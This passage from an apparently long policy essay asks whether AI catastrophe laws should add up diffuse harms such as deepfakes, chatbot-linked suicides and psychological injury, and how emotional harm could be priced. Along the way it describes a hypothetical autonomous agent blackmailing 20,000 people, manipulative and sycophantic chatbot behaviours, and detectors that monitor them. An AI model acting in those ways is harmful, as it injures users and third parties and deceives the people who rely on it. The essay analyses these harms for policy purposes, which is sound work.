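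By 1 December that coordinated group had grown to 33 suits, according to Focal News' *Lebanese Family Joins San Francisco Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide* (2026). Some plaintiffs are alive and suing over delusions or other harm, so 33 is not a count of deaths. The events also span more than one year, so the lawsuits do not show 100 deaths from one company's chatbots in any twelve months, although many families may never sue or may not know what their relative discussed with a chatbot.

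The number of users at risk is far larger. OpenAI estimated in October 2025 that about 0.15% of ChatGPT's weekly users, or more than a million people a week at the time, had conversations with explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent. The estimate comes from the company's own analysis of conversations and describes users' states of mind, not ChatGPT's effect on them.

Lesser harms are harder to count. *Move Fast and Mend Things* (Rowe, Srivastava and colleagues, 2026) used an AI model to search 5.7 million Reddit posts from January 2025 to June 2026. The model labelled 575,000 of them as describing harm from AI, including grief over discontinued AI companions. Two researchers checked a sample and found that about 30% of the posts labelled as harm did not qualify. The collection also includes anxiety about things that have not happened. A law that added up distress over twelve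 months would need far better records than these.

### Three cases under three rules

The table applies each law as written to three invented cases. It assumes that a frontier model is involved in all of them.

| Case | SB 53: single incident | SB 1047: conduct or series | ARCH Act: any twelve months |
|---|---|---|---|
| One autonomous agent blackmails 20,000 people | Perhaps one incident, but it needs more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in property losses | Harms add up, but they need mass casualties or $500 million of damage | Harms add up, but they need 100 deaths or 500 physical injuries or illnesses |
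| 20,000 users each make one deepfake | No, because the incidents are separate and users direct the model | Probably not, because users direct the model | Harms add up, but distress is not a listed harm |
| 100 suicides in a year are linked to one company's chatbots | No, because the incidents are separate and the conduct is not listed | Uncertain | Yes, if the chatbots caused the deaths |

The blackmail agent is the easiest case for adding up harm. One system carries out one scheme against all 20,000 victims, and its owner started it with one decision, so a court could reasonably call this a single incident even under California's rule. Deaths could then reach the threshold much sooner than ransom payments, as with the smaller blackmail system described earlier. Under the ARCH Act the payments might not count at all, because the bill refers to "damage to property" without the words "loss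 of," which California's law includes.

Whether the 20,000 deepfakes count as one catastrophe depends on both how a law aggregates incidents and which harms it includes. If California added distress to its list of harms, the images would still be 20,000 separate incidents that users had requested. The ARCH Act would put all 20,000 images into one total regardless of who directed the model, but humiliation would add nothing to that total. To cover this case, legislators would have to combine the ARCH Act's aggregation rule with a definition that includes emotional harm.

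Counting the 100 suicides as one catastrophe would not require the law to recognize new kinds of harm. The ARCH Act counts deaths over twelve months, whatever led to them, so the developer could be strictly liable without anyone putting a value on distress. The bill does not specify what a bereaved family would recover, so a state's ordinary wrongful death rules would presumably decide whether the family received money for its grief. Emotional harm could therefore affect how much the developer paid without affecting whether the harm was catastrophic.

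California's SB 53 excludes the same 100 deaths because they happened in separate conversations and because encouraging suicide is not on its list of crimes. It is harder to say whether SB 1047 would have counted them. That bill covered a much wider range of crimes, and deliberately encouraging a suicide is a felony in California. Many people would use the bill's phrase "mass casualties" only for a single disaster, though the clause did not say so.

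### The argument from scale

The case for adding up diffuse harm has four premises.

1. Each victim suffers a harm that the law already takes seriously when it happens to one person.
2. The same harm to 20,000 people is much worse than to one person.
3. A catastrophe law is concerned with the total harm, not with how it is spread among the victims.
4. One model contributes to all of the harms, and its developer can foresee and reduce the total through its own decisions.

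If all four are true, a developer that can prevent harm that is very large in total should have to plan for it or answer for it, just as it would for a single disaster of the same size.

The first premise is true for sexual deepfakes, extortion and deaths, but not for every kind of upset that people report on social media. Few people would reject the second for serious harms. The third has some support in existing law. If a cyberattack took $100 from each of 11 million bank accounts, California would count $1.1 billion in lost property, even though no account holder had suffered a catastrophe. California law therefore already adds small losses together, provided they come from one incident.

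Because of that proviso, the fourth premise matters most. Losses from a single incident share a cause. A twelve-month rule instead treats losses as connected because they involve the same developer, and the main objections are that this connection isn't close enough.

A twelve-month total also depends heavily on how many users a company has. Suppose one chatbot has a billion users and causes one death a year per ten million users, while another has 50 million users and causes one death a year per million. The first causes 100 deaths and the second 50, although the second is ten times as dangerous to each user. Supporters can accept this because catastrophe laws address total harm and larger companies can pay for more safeguards. But it makes crossing the threshold poor evidence that a developer was careless.

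### Independent wrongdoers

Each user who requests a sexual deepfake makes a choice, and the law usually holds people responsible for their own wrongs. A crowbar manufacturer, for example, isn't liable for a year's burglaries as if they were one large theft. *Kids & Teens Safety Regulations for AI Chatbots Could Backfire*, an article by the US technology policy advocacy group Public Knowledge, raises a similar objection to the AI LEAD Act, a federal bill on product liability for AI. It warns that people who publish open models could be liable for harm from countless uses that they did not foresee and had little power to control.

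One reply is that catastrophe laws already count harm done by human wrongdoers. SB 53 covers a model that gives expert help to somebody building a biological weapon, even though that person chooses to use it. So a user's choice is not always a reason to exclude the harm. But this does not justify adding up harms from separate acts by unconnected people, because in the weapons case a single plot causes all of the deaths.

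A better reply is that a company running a model on its own computers has more control than the crowbar manufacturer, which cannot see what its customers do. The company can inspect requests and refuse them. Grok's output rose fourteenfold around the time Musk promoted the feature with an edited picture of himself in a bikini, and it fell significantly after X restricted access. The company's decisions strongly affected the total, as the fourth premise requires. Blocking repeat offenders would also have helped, unless they had opened new accounts. Nine accounts produced a fifth of the confirmed cases in the data from February and March.

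The reply is much weaker for open weights, because a developer cannot inspect requests on other people's computers or withdraw copies it has released. The ARCH Act's five-year rule makes the developer consider this before release. The rule is reasonable if the developer skipped obvious safety tests. It is harsher if somebody else removes the model's safeguards four years later, although the harm would still have to be reasonably foreseeable. The worry about small open-source teams mostly does not apply to the ARCH Act, which covers only developers that have trained a model with more than 10^26 operations.

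### Doubtful causation

The 100 suicides count under the ARCH Act only if the company's models caused them. A link between a death and a chatbot is easy to find but is weak evidence of causation. About nine in every 100,000 people worldwide die by suicide each year. If a chatbot had 500 million users with the same rate, about 45,000 of them would die by suicide each year even if the chatbot had no effect on anyone, and many would probably have discussed their distress with it.

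Statistics could show an effect without identifying the victims. Suppose careful studies found that the chatbot raised the suicide rate among its users by 1%, causing about 450 deaths, well above the threshold. A family with no other evidence could not show that the chatbot had probably caused its relative's death, because 99 out of 100 suicides among users would have happened anyway. As a result, perhaps nobody could recover damages from the developer for the catastrophe it had caused.

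Conversation records are the best answer to this problem. In the case Focal News reported, the complaint alleges that a 15-year-old asked ChatGPT whether he should kill himself, and that it neither ended the conversation nor alerted emergency services. Such records can show what the chatbot wrote, how it responded to warnings and how the user's plans developed. What the user would have done without the chatbot remains uncertain, but courts decide similar questions in other suicide cases. A coordinated proceeding also helps, because plaintiffs need to prove facts about a model's design only once.

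To claim strict liability under the ARCH Act, a family must prove the cause of its own relative's death, as in an ordinary suit, and also show that the developer's models caused at least 99 others. If the evidence fails for two deaths out of 101, the strict liability claims fail for everyone. Negligence claims would remain, but this is a serious problem for a law meant to spare victims an impossible burden of proof.

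The total also leaves out any lives the chatbot saves. If a chatbot persuaded 1,000 people to seek help and caused 100 others to die, the bill would treat the 100 deaths as a catastrophe. This is normal for compensation, because courts do not usually let a defendant subtract the people it helped from those it harmed. But a total that counts only the deaths would be a poor reason to withdraw the model.

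The objection is weaker against laws that require developers to plan for risks. A developer assessing a risk doesn't have to identify which users would die, and an estimated 1% rise in suicides would give it good reason to improve the model. SB 53 also requires only that a model "materially contribute" to the harm, so the model doesn't have to be the main cause. Counting separate deaths over a year is therefore more practical in a law like California's than in one that makes developers pay for harm.

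### Substitute models

A developer can also argue that the harm would have happened without its model. A user who wanted a sexual deepfake could have gone to another app, and a user in despair could have talked to a different chatbot. Anthropic's first safety policy, from 2023, made this a formal test by limiting catastrophes to devastation that was "directly caused by an AI model and wouldn't have occurred without it", as quoted in Kasirzadeh's *Measurement challenges in AI catastrophic risk governance and safety frameworks* (2024).

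Determined abusers who lose access to one deepfake tool will often find another, because there are plenty of substitutes. Fontana and colleagues cite studies of 20 websites and 29 apps that undress people in photographs, and another study that found many downloadable models for making deepfakes of people without their consent. They also cite a study of three forums where people made such images, which found that a new US regulation did not suppress the activity.

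But most people who used Grok were probably not that determined. Conger and colleagues compare its output with Mr. Deepfakes, one of the largest forums for fake sexual videos, which hosted 43,000 videos of 3,800 people at its peak in 2023. The comparison is rough, because videos take more work than edited photographs and the estimates for Grok include images of people in swimwear. Even so, it is hard to explain Grok's 1.8 million images in nine days as abuse that merely moved from elsewhere. Much of the demand seems to have arisen because the tool was free and built into a popular social network.

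How much weight to give the fact that some harms would have happened anyway depends on why the harms are being counted. If 18,000 of the 20,000 deepfakes would have appeared without the model, blocking it would prevent only 2,000, and a regulator deciding whether to block it should use the smaller number. A victim seeking compensation has good reason to object to leaving out the other 18,000. A wrongdoer who causes an injury normally cannot escape liability by arguing that others were ready to cause the same one, because then every developer could blame the rest and nobody would be responsible.

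SB 53 partly follows this reasoning, since a developer cannot claim the law's exclusion for public information just because a competitor's model gives the same answer.

Kasirzadeh adds that several models could each stay below a catastrophic threshold but exceed it together, which a definition that considers one model at a time would miss. The ARCH Act solves part of this problem by adding up harm from all of one developer's models, but it would still miss 120 deaths if two companies' models each caused 60. Counting harm across the whole industry would include those deaths, but whether a company crossed the threshold would then depend on its competitors' safety as well as its own. An industry-wide count might suit a public report on total harm, but it would be much harder to justify as a reason to make one developer pay.

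## Whether emotional harm can be measured

Any rule that adds harms together needs a unit to add them in. Deaths come in whole numbers and property losses in dollars, but humiliation and fear have no obvious unit. The measurability argument treats this as a sufficient reason to leave emotional harm out of a catastrophic threshold:

1. A court or regulator must be able to check whether the harm has crossed the threshold.
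2. A developer must be able to forecast, before releasing a model, whether it could cause harm on that scale.
3. Emotional harm has no agreed unit and no agreed price.
4. Without a unit or a price, nobody can check or forecast a total.

So, the argument concludes, the law should not count emotional harm.

A witness before the industry committee of Canada's parliament made a similar complaint about a definition of harm for AI systems. According to the transcript on openparliament.ca, the witness said the definition listed psychological and economic harm with "no calibration for what harm is really defined as" and contained no test. The objection applied equally to both kinds of harm, and the witness wanted a test of "material harm" rather than a shorter list. A legislature can add a test if a workable one exists, so the complaint alone does not show that psychological harm should be left out.

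### Checking and forecasting

The first premise is hard to reject, because a threshold that nobody could check would be unfair to developers and useless to victims. But checking a threshold does not require an exact total. If every reasonable estimate is at least ten times the threshold, a court can apply the law without deciding which estimate is right.

Existing thresholds can be arbitrary too. Kasirzadeh criticizes AI companies' safety policies for not rigorously justifying their numbers. Somebody has to decide whether a catastrophe begins at 10,000 deaths or 100,000, and a company might argue for the higher figure to avoid stricter rules. But even an arbitrary death threshold can be easy to check. If the threshold for emotional harm were an amount of money, companies could dispute the value placed on each victim's suffering as well as the threshold itself.

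How much the second premise matters depends on what the law does. A planning duty like SB 53's requires a developer to judge whether its model could cause harm above the threshold, but not to predict exactly how much. Under a law that makes developers pay for harm, a court adds up the losses afterwards, and forecasting matters mainly because a company should be able to know what it might owe. A power to block a model depends much more on forecasts, because the judge has to act before anyone is hurt.

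Forecasting emotional harm requires estimating how many people will be harmed and how badly each will suffer. The number of victims is not obviously harder to predict than the death toll of a biological attack. A company that runs an image generator can count and limit requests, although demand can surge, as it did with Grok. Severity is harder to handle because calculating total damage in money requires assigning a monetary value to each victim's suffering.

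### Jury awards

US juries routinely award money for suffering. They hear evidence about how the victim's life has changed and then choose a sum. Under California's standard instruction, jurors have no fixed standard for choosing it and must use their judgement and common sense. As a result, awards vary widely, even for physical injuries of about equal severity. In experiments, mock jurors tend to award more when the victim's lawyer asks for more.

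A jury award for emotional harm reflects what one group of jurors thought fair for one claimant. Awards are also a poor guide to the average victim's harm, since most claims settle before trial, often privately, and people with minor losses seldom sue because a lawsuit would cost more than they could win. A regulator that multiplied the average award by 20,000 victims would probably be treating everyone's harm as unusually serious.

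Judges in England and Wales use published guidelines that give a range of compensation for each level of psychiatric injury, so similar claimants should receive similar amounts. These amounts are a shared convention, and another country could set them twice as high without being wrong about how much anyone suffers.

### Statutory damages for sexual images

Legislatures can avoid case-by-case valuation by writing a sum into the law. The North Dakota Legislative Assembly's *House Bill No. 1351* (2025) allows people to sue over real, altered or computer-generated sexual images. A victim who wins can recover either her actual damages, including damages for emotional distress alone, or statutory damages of up to $10,000 from each defendant, whichever is greater. She can also recover the defendant's profits and punitive damages.

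The $10,000 is the most a victim can receive from each defendant under North Dakota's law without proving a larger loss, so it does not measure how much she suffered. A jury could award $100,000 for proven distress. If five people unlawfully share the same image, statutory damages could reach $50,000, while a victim whose image only one person shared could get at most $10,000 in statutory damages, even if she suffered more.

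The federal bill, the U.S. Congress' *DEFIANCE Act of 2025*, sets much higher figures. A victim of a sexual deepfake could choose between her actual damages and a fixed $150,000, or $250,000 if the conduct is connected with sexual assault, stalking or harassment, or an attempt at one of them. The Senate passed the bill on 13 January 2026, but CBS News' *Paris Hilton returns to Capitol to push for House vote on deepfake porn bill* (2026) reports that it had stalled in the House by 17 November. The advocacy group Fight for the Future warns in *Pass the DEFIANCE Act!* that supporters will have to start again if the House does not vote before its December break.

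Congress would set these sums for people who knowingly make, share or request a deepfake while knowing, or recklessly disregarding, that the person shown has not consented. Large fixed sums can deter such people, make it worthwhile for a lawyer to take the case, and spare the victim from describing her distress in detail to a court. None of these purposes requires the sum to equal the harm. A threshold law that adopted the $150,000 figure would measure the harm a developer failed to prevent with a sum meant for deliberate wrongdoers.

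Other states have chosen different amounts or none. Ryan, Vance and Boley (2025), in *2025 State AI Laws Expand Liability, Raise Insurance Risks*, report that California's law on companion chatbots allows statutory damages starting at $1,000 per violation. New Hampshire's law, which covers chatbots that encourage children to harm themselves, among other things, has the same minimum. Michigan lets deepfake victims claim for mental anguish without a fixed sum. The highest of these statutory figures, $250,000, is 250 times the lowest. They cover different wrongs, so some of the difference is reasonable, but they don't give regulators a single amount for emotional harm.

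### Official estimates of the cost of crime

Governments also put prices on suffering when they decide whether a policy is worth its cost. *Economic and social costs of crime 2019 to 2020* (Haslam, Acres and colleagues, 2026), written for the Home office, the British interior ministry, estimates that crimes against individuals in England and Wales cost about £60.8 billion that year. Physical and emotional harm to victims made up £28.7 billion of this, or 47%, compared with £7.4 billion for stolen or damaged property.

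For each offence, the estimates include an average sum for physical and emotional harm combined, which is £26,340 for a rape, £4,210 for other sexual offences and £360 for a fraud. These sums leave out the fear that a victim's relatives feel. Haslam and colleagues warn that the costs per crime show relative sizes and "should not be treated as precise estimates".

The Home Office estimates have no separate category for sexual deepfakes. The harm to 20,000 victims would total about £84 million at the rate for other sexual offences and about £527 million at the rate for rape. Both totals are below $1 billion, whereas the sums in the DEFIANCE Act would put the total for the same number of victims well above it. The Home Office aims to estimate an average loss of quality of life, so it has no reason to add anything for deterrence.

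The UK Government's *Online Safety act enactment impact assessment*, from October 2024, gave a larger estimate: online harm would cost £254 billion or more over ten years if the government did nothing. That total includes only the harms its analysts could quantify. According to a minister's answer in Parallel Parliament's *Internet* (2025), these include cyberstalking, cyberbullying, hate crime and some kinds of fraud.

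The government could use such a rough figure because it only needed to judge whether the act's benefits would exceed its costs. In its central scenario, the act would pay for itself if it reduced online harm by 1.3%. If the true harm were only a tenth of the estimate, the act would need to reduce it by about 13%. A very large error may therefore not change the result of a cost-benefit analysis when the benefits far exceed the costs, but the same error could change whether harm meets a threshold unless the total is far from it.

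Surveys of victims have a different limitation. The Victims' Commissioner, who represents the interests of crime victims in England and Wales, collected more than 500 survey responses about online abuse. Victims of intimate image abuse reported the highest levels of harm. This ranking can help a legislature decide which online abuse to tackle first, but it does not show how much worse image abuse is than stalking, or how many stalking victims would together suffer as much harm as one victim of image abuse.

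### Quality-adjusted life years

Health economists have a non-monetary unit for suffering, the quality-adjusted life year (QALY). One QALY is one year in full health. To value an illness, researchers can ask members of the public how much life they would give up to avoid it. Someone who is indifferent between ten years with a certain level of depression and eight years in full health values each year with that depression at 0.8 QALYs, a loss of 0.2 QALYs per year.

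A government can turn this into money by choosing a value for one QALY:

cost per victim = loss of quality × years × value of a QALY

Suppose the government values a year in full health at $100,000, and a psychiatric injury reduces a victim's quality of life by a quarter for two years. The cost per victim is 0.25 × 2 × $100,000, or $50,000. If all 20,000 victims of a deepfake tool had this injury, the total would be $1 billion. If only 2,000 had it and the others recovered quickly, the total would be little more than $100 million.

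Quality-adjusted life years (QALYs) are more systematic than a jury award, because they separate the severity of an illness from its duration and treat all victims alike. But they measure loss of health, and the standard questionnaires cover things like pain, mobility and anxiety. A woman who stays healthy but loses the trust of her colleagues may show almost no loss, so QALYs suit psychiatric injury better than humiliation. The quality ratings also often come from people who have to imagine the illness, and a government still has to decide what a year of health is worth.

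### The price of 20,000 victims

Suppose a legislature amended its monetary threshold to include emotional harm and counted all the victims of one deepfake tool together. Whether the harm to 20,000 victims met the threshold would depend on which price the legislature adopted for emotional harm.

| Price per victim | One possible basis | Total | At least $500 million (SB 1047)? | More than $1 billion (SB 53)? |
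|---|---|---|---|---|
| $1,000 | Minimum per violation in California's chatbot law | $20 million | No | No |
| $10,000 | North Dakota's maximum statutory damages per defendant | $200 million | No | No |
| $25,000 | A quarter of a QALY, valued at $100,000 per QALY | $500 million | Yes | No |
| $50,000 | Half a QALY at the same value | $1 billion | Yes | No, but one more victim would be enough |
| $150,000 | Standard sum in the DEFIANCE Act | $3 billion | Yes | Yes |
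| $250,000 | Higher sum in the DEFIANCE Act | $5 billion | Yes | Yes |

The same people suffer in the same way in every row, but the total ranges from 2% of California's threshold to five times that amount. A developer could predict the number of victims perfectly and still not know whether the result would legally count as a catastrophe.

The price assigned to each victim's distress determines whether an incident exceeds $1 billion only if there are more than 4,000 victims but no more than a million. An incident with 3,000 victims would be below the threshold even at $250,000 each, the highest price in the table, and one with two million would be above it even at $1,000 each, the lowest. Many of the realistic cases fall within that range. For example, if the FBI's roughly 75,000 sexual extortion complaints for 2025 all counted together, the victims' distress would come to anything from $75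 million to almost $19 billion.

The third premise is largely correct when harm is totaled in money. There are many ways to price emotional harm, each sensible for its purpose, but the resulting figures differ far too much to be used in a threshold.

### Counting diagnosed injuries

The argument is weaker if the law counts people, because nobody then has to put a monetary value on their suffering. If 10% of the 20,000 victims developed a psychiatric injury because of the images, that would be 2,000 people, which is 40 times California's threshold of 50 and four times the 500-injury threshold in the Future of Life Institute's model bill.

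The result is also much less sensitive to error in the assumed rate of 10%. California's limit would require 51 injuries, or about one victim in 390, so the incident would still qualify if the assumed rate were nearly 40 times too high. Under the model bill's limit of 500, the rate could be four times too high. A developer could therefore make a useful forecast without knowing the rate precisely.

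But this calculation depends on the injury rate, and the 10% used here is only an assumption. According to the findings in the U.S. Congress bill, deepfake victims "may experience depression, anxiety, and suicidal ideation", but the findings don't include an estimate of how many do. The 10% also refers to injuries that the images caused, which are harder to count than diagnoses because some people in any group of 20,000 will become depressed or anxious during a year for other reasons. If 10% of victims had a new diagnosis and 8% would have had one anyway, the images would have caused about 400 injuries, which is still above California's threshold of 50 but no longer reaches 500.

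Researchers could estimate the difference by comparing victims with similar people who had not appeared in faked images. As with deaths linked to chatbots, such a statistical total might be enough for a planning duty but not for compensating particular victims.

A count of diagnoses misses some victims, but diagnosis has published criteria and a second clinician can check it, so it comes close to the test the Canadian witness wanted. A headcount of psychiatric injuries might still be a poor rule, because such a low limit might cover far more events than legislators intended.

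### Measuring psychological harm from chatbots

Harm from a chatbot is harder to observe than harm from a deepfake, because there may be no single wrongful act. In *Harmful Traits of AI Companions*, Knox, Bradford and colleagues (2025) count people as harmed if they are worse off than they would have been without the companion, or with a more responsibly designed one. Nobody can observe either alternative in a user's chat history. A lonely person who talks to a chatbot every night may be lonely because of it, or may be using it because she was already lonely. Knox and colleagues present most of the links between companions' traits and harm to users as hypotheses for later research.

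A group of Microsoft researchers decided not to measure harm at all. Akpinar, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Risk, Not Harm*, argue that psychological harm may develop over many conversations and depends on the user's circumstances, which a monitoring system cannot see. They built detectors for things a chatbot writes that could plausibly contribute to harm. They chose eight behaviours that were narrow enough to define and visible in a single response:

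- claiming to be conscious
- claiming human experiences, such as a childhood
- claiming to have a physical body
- claiming to have emotions
- asking the user to stay or return for the chatbot's own sake
- presenting itself as better than human relationships or a substitute for them
- promising to agree with the user whatever the evidence or consequences
- helping the user to spy on, expose or manipulate somebody else

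To train the detectors, the researchers used an AI model to generate prompts and conversations designed to provoke each behaviour, and collected 47,062 responses to them from several leading models. An AI judge assessed each response three times for every behaviour, and the majority verdict became the label. One human annotator checked 2,959 of the labels and agreed with 92.4% of them.

The best detector worked in two stages. A classifier picked out suspicious responses, and an AI judge then confirmed or rejected them. On human-labelled responses set aside for testing, about 86% of its flags were correct and it found about 76% of the real cases, averaged over the eight behaviours. All the detectors did much worse on claims of emotion. The first stage also lowered the cost of monitoring by cutting the number of calls to the judge by 97.1% on a sample of ordinary conversations from WildChat,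 a public collection.

The researchers then tried the detector on conversations from people whose chats showed signs of delusion. It flagged 14.9% of 6,237 chatbot responses, compared with 1.5% of 10,066 responses in the WildChat sample. The 1.5% figure is doubtful because the detector flags a response only if the AI judge agrees, yet the paper reports that the judge alone flagged only 0.4% of the WildChat responses.

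In the delusion data, the behaviours came in clusters. After a flagged response, the same behaviour appeared in the next one between 3.6 and 7.3 times as often as its overall rate would predict. A chatbot that starts behaving this way may tend to continue, or some conversations may contain much more of the behaviour than others. Either way, repeated flags are a stronger reason to look into a conversation than a single flag, which may be harmless.

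Even observable behaviour can be hard to classify. The AI judge working alone flagged 26.7% of responses from Replika, a companion chatbot, for claiming to have a body. About three-quarters of the flagged responses described actions between asterisks, a common way of writing role-play. A reader could take a line about holding the user's hand as a claim to have a hand or as part of a story that both sides understand.

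Akpinar and colleagues state that a detection is not evidence of harm to any user, and that other research must establish which patterns predict harm. Their results therefore cannot show whether a chatbot has crossed a threshold of 50 injuries or $1 billion in damage. But they weaken the second premise as it applies to planning duties, because a developer can test a model for these behaviours before release and monitor them afterwards without estimating anyone's suffering.

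The method is of little use in the deepfake and blackmail cases. The detectors process text, so they would miss a sexual image. Seven of the eight behaviours concern how a chatbot presents itself or relates to its user, but victims of deepfakes and blackmail may never have used the product. Only the last behaviour, helping to violate somebody else's privacy, comes close to describing these cases, and it was too rare in the delusion data for the researchers to analyse its clustering.

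A randomised trial can measure harm more directly. If researchers randomly assign some volunteers to use a chatbot and others not to, a later difference in mental health is good evidence of the chatbot's effect. The Microsoft paper cites Fang and colleagues' (2025) controlled study of extended chatbot use as an example of measuring users' outcomes. However, trials are poor at detecting rare injuries. An injury affecting one user in 100,000 would probably not appear in a trial of 1,000 people, but it would affect 5,000 of a chatbot's 500 million users. A developer could therefore run a careful trial, find no harm, and still release a model that injures far more than 50 people.

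### Losses from cyberattacks

People who want to count emotional harm can reply that threshold laws already rely on uncertain estimates, especially for cyberattacks. Haslam and colleagues left fraud and cybercrime against businesses out of their totals because they had no data covering both reported and unreported cases, and lacked evidence on matters such as the output lost when an attack shuts down a network. They estimated 876,000 cybercrimes against individuals in a year when the authorities recorded 26,215. A developer trying to predict whether an attack on a port would cost $800 million or $1.2 billion may have little evidence to use.

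The same estimates suggest that a threshold that counts only property damage would miss much of the harm. The average cybercrime against an individual, meaning a virus or unauthorised access to personal information, cost £60 in stolen or damaged property and £270 in physical and emotional harm to the victim, more than four times as much.

The reply shows that a threshold law can work with rough figures, but emotional harm is still harder to measure than financial loss. After an attack on a port, investigators can examine repair bills, cancelled orders and the price of new equipment. They may disagree about the value of lost business, but better records will usually bring their estimates closer together. Better evidence about a deepfake victim can show how long she was ill and whether she stopped working, but people who agree on all the facts can still disagree about whether to value her humiliation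 at $10,000 or $150,000.

A legislature could end that disagreement by setting a dollar amount per victim in the statute. At $50,000 per victim, a threshold of more than $1 billion would mean more than 20,000 victims. The threshold would then depend only on the number of victims, and it would be clearer to write that number directly.

California's SB 53 counts deaths without assigning them a dollar value. If it used the Home Office's cost of about £3.3 million per homicide, 50 deaths would come to roughly £167 million, far below the law's $1 billion damage threshold. Legislators did not need an agreed price for a life to count deaths, so the lack of an agreed price is not enough reason to exclude psychiatric injuries, which can be diagnosed and counted. Distress without a diagnosis is harder to measure because it has no agreed price either, and counting everyone who was upset would treat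 a bad afternoon and years of humiliation as the same injury.

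## What a catastrophe law should cover

Clinicians can diagnose psychiatric injuries and regulators could count them, but a legislature would still have to decide whether they belong in a law about catastrophes. Most people who want a narrow law accept that emotional harm can be serious, but they argue that a law covering common harms would be worse at preventing rare disasters.

### Rare disasters and common harms

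Frontier AI laws require a few companies to prepare for events that have hardly ever happened, whereas people make sexual deepfakes every day. The OECD's *YouTube and X Drive Millions to AI Nudify Apps, Enabling Deepfake Abuse* (2026) summarises research by the Institute for Strategic Dialogue, which found that between December 2025 and March 2026, YouTube and X sent more than 5.7 million users to apps that undress people in photographs. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) cites a survey of more than 16,000 people in ten countries, in which 2.2% said someone had generated intimate images of them without their consent.

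At that rate, a country with 50 million adults would have 1.1 million victims. If only one victim in a thousand developed a psychiatric injury, there would be 1,100 injuries, more than 20 times California's limit of 50. The images come from many tools, but a single popular tool could exceed the limit in an ordinary month if the law added its victims together. Officials who received a catastrophe report every month would probably stop treating them as urgent.

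In *AI's Frontier Is Moving. Its Legal Definition Should Too*, Maldonado defends a narrow law on similar grounds. She worries mainly about how many models the law would cover, and expects the number to grow from a handful to more than 200 by 2030 if the computing threshold stays at 10^26 operations. She argues that covering too many models weakens rules meant for exceptional cases. She would leave discrimination, surveillance and misuse of data to laws on how people use AI, and keep frontier laws for how developers build it.

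Adding a kind of harm would not bring in any more models or developers, so her point about numbers does not directly apply. Her distinction between building and using is also hard to apply to image generation, because a developer's training choices affect whether a model will undress a real person on request. As she notes, the EU's code of practice for the most capable models lists harmful manipulation alongside weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control. Europe has therefore included one risk that works through people's minds without including every harm.

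Another reason for engineers to study smaller harms is that a developer that looks only for disasters may miss early signs of a dangerous fault. In *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026) discuss systems that pursue a wrongly specified goal, and ask whether this fault becomes a hazard only once it could cause billions of dollars in damage. They also mention sycophancy, a model's tendency to tell users what they want to hear, which could cause psychological harm well short of a catastrophe. A law can require developers to study such harms without calling them catastrophes.

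The worry about focus applies most strongly to counting every kind of distress. A legislature could largely address it by counting only psychiatric injuries and setting a much higher threshold for them, such as 5,000.

### Regulators' capacity

An agency that hires experts on pathogens and computer security would also need psychiatrists if its law covered emotional harm, and with a fixed budget it would have less money for its original work. The technology journalist Reed Albergotti compared the widening of AI safety to making OSHA, the US workplace safety agency, responsible for preventing discrimination and retaining laid-off workers. The philosopher John Tasioulas complained that the declaration from the 2023 AI Safety Summit had stretched "safety" to "pretty much all values under the sun". Fearnley and colleagues quote both men with some sympathy.

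But both complaints are about rights, jobs and social goals. A diagnosed illness is much closer to what safety agencies already handle. In California and New York, developers carry out the assessments and the state mostly receives the results, which limits the extra work for officials. Fearnley and colleagues suggest that safety engineers work with mental health professionals, and point out that similar partnerships helped when safety assessments began to include environmental damage.

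A legislature can also fix a staff shortage by funding more positions. The objection is harder to answer when an agency has to decide quickly whether to block a model, because hiring more psychiatrists would not let it gather several months of evidence in a week.

### Lawful speech and images

A developer held responsible for users' distress has a reason to make its model refuse anything upsetting. A cartoon can humiliate a politician, a novel about abuse can distress its readers, and an accurate answer about a disease can frighten a patient. Refusing such requests does the developer little harm, but the user loses something lawful and usually has nobody to appeal to. US courts have recognized the same danger in lawsuits over distress. In *Hustler Magazine v. Falwell* (1988), a well-known minister could not recover damages for a crude parody, partly because juries could otherwise punish satire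 they disliked.

The usual proposal for counting emotional harm without covering satire and fiction is to limit which conduct the law covers, as well as which harms. California's SB 53 already pairs its list of harms with a list of conduct that includes extortion. If legislators added making sexual images of people without their consent, the resulting humiliation could count.

A cautious developer would still block some lawful images, such as sexualised images that people request of themselves, because a model cannot easily verify consent. That loss is fairly small compared with the abuse the law would prevent. A general clause on emotional distress would threaten speech much more, because almost any kind of content distresses somebody.

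### Open models for video and audio

In the LessWrong exchange of September 2024, commenter Yair Halberstadt saw no reason to leave deepfakes and fraud out of SB 1047. Halberstadt thought that if someone used a model to commit $500 million of fraud, its developer should probably have been more careful about releasing it. ChristianKl answered that covering such cases would in effect outlaw open-source models for generating video and audio. ChristianKl thought that could be a reasonable decision, but not one that anyone could call "mild", as leogao had. The two therefore disagreed less than they seemed to, because ChristianKl was objecting to how the law's supporters described it rather than to Halberstadt's view of what it should cover.

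Halberstadt's view resembles the ordinary rule of negligence, except that it treats the size of the loss as evidence of carelessness. Size is weak evidence by itself, because criminals also commit enormous frauds by telephone and bank transfer, and few people conclude that the telephone companies were careless. The example also involves stolen money, which most thresholds already count, so it does not show that they should count humiliation.

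ChristianKl's prediction has better support now than it had in 2024. *Deepfakes on Demand* (2025) identified almost 35,000 downloadable models for making deepfakes, most of them on the website Civitai, with just under 15 million downloads since November 2022. Users had made many of the models by adapting open image models such as Flux. The Internet Watch Foundation, a British charity that works to remove child abuse images from the internet, reports in *AI-Generated Child Sexual Abuse* (2026) that someone can adapt a model to produce realistic images of a particular child with as few as 20 photographs and 15 minutes of work.

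A developer that publishes the weights of an image model can therefore foresee this abuse but cannot stop it later. If a law made the developer pay for all the resulting distress without proof of fault, hardly anyone would publish such a model. That would also hurt film-makers, researchers and people who use synthetic speech because they have lost their voices.

Other laws would be much less restrictive. SB 1047 would have required reasonable care, so a developer might have met its duty by removing sexual images from the training data, even though a determined user could train the model on new ones. A planning law would let the developer release the model after publishing an assessment. "In effect outlawed" therefore fairly describes what strict liability or a power to block models might do, but not what every law that counts emotional harm would do. Frontier laws also don't cover most of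 today's image models, because these need too little computing power.

### Grave mental harm and lost property

Suppose an AI-assisted cyberattack destroys a $1.2 billion data centre. Nobody is hurt, and an insurer pays to replace it. Suppose also that an automated blackmail system leaves 5,000 teenagers severely depressed for two years, but collects little money and causes no deaths. Few people would consider the cyberattack worse, yet it counts as catastrophic under California's law. The blackmail counts only if "serious injury" includes psychiatric injury, which is doubtful.

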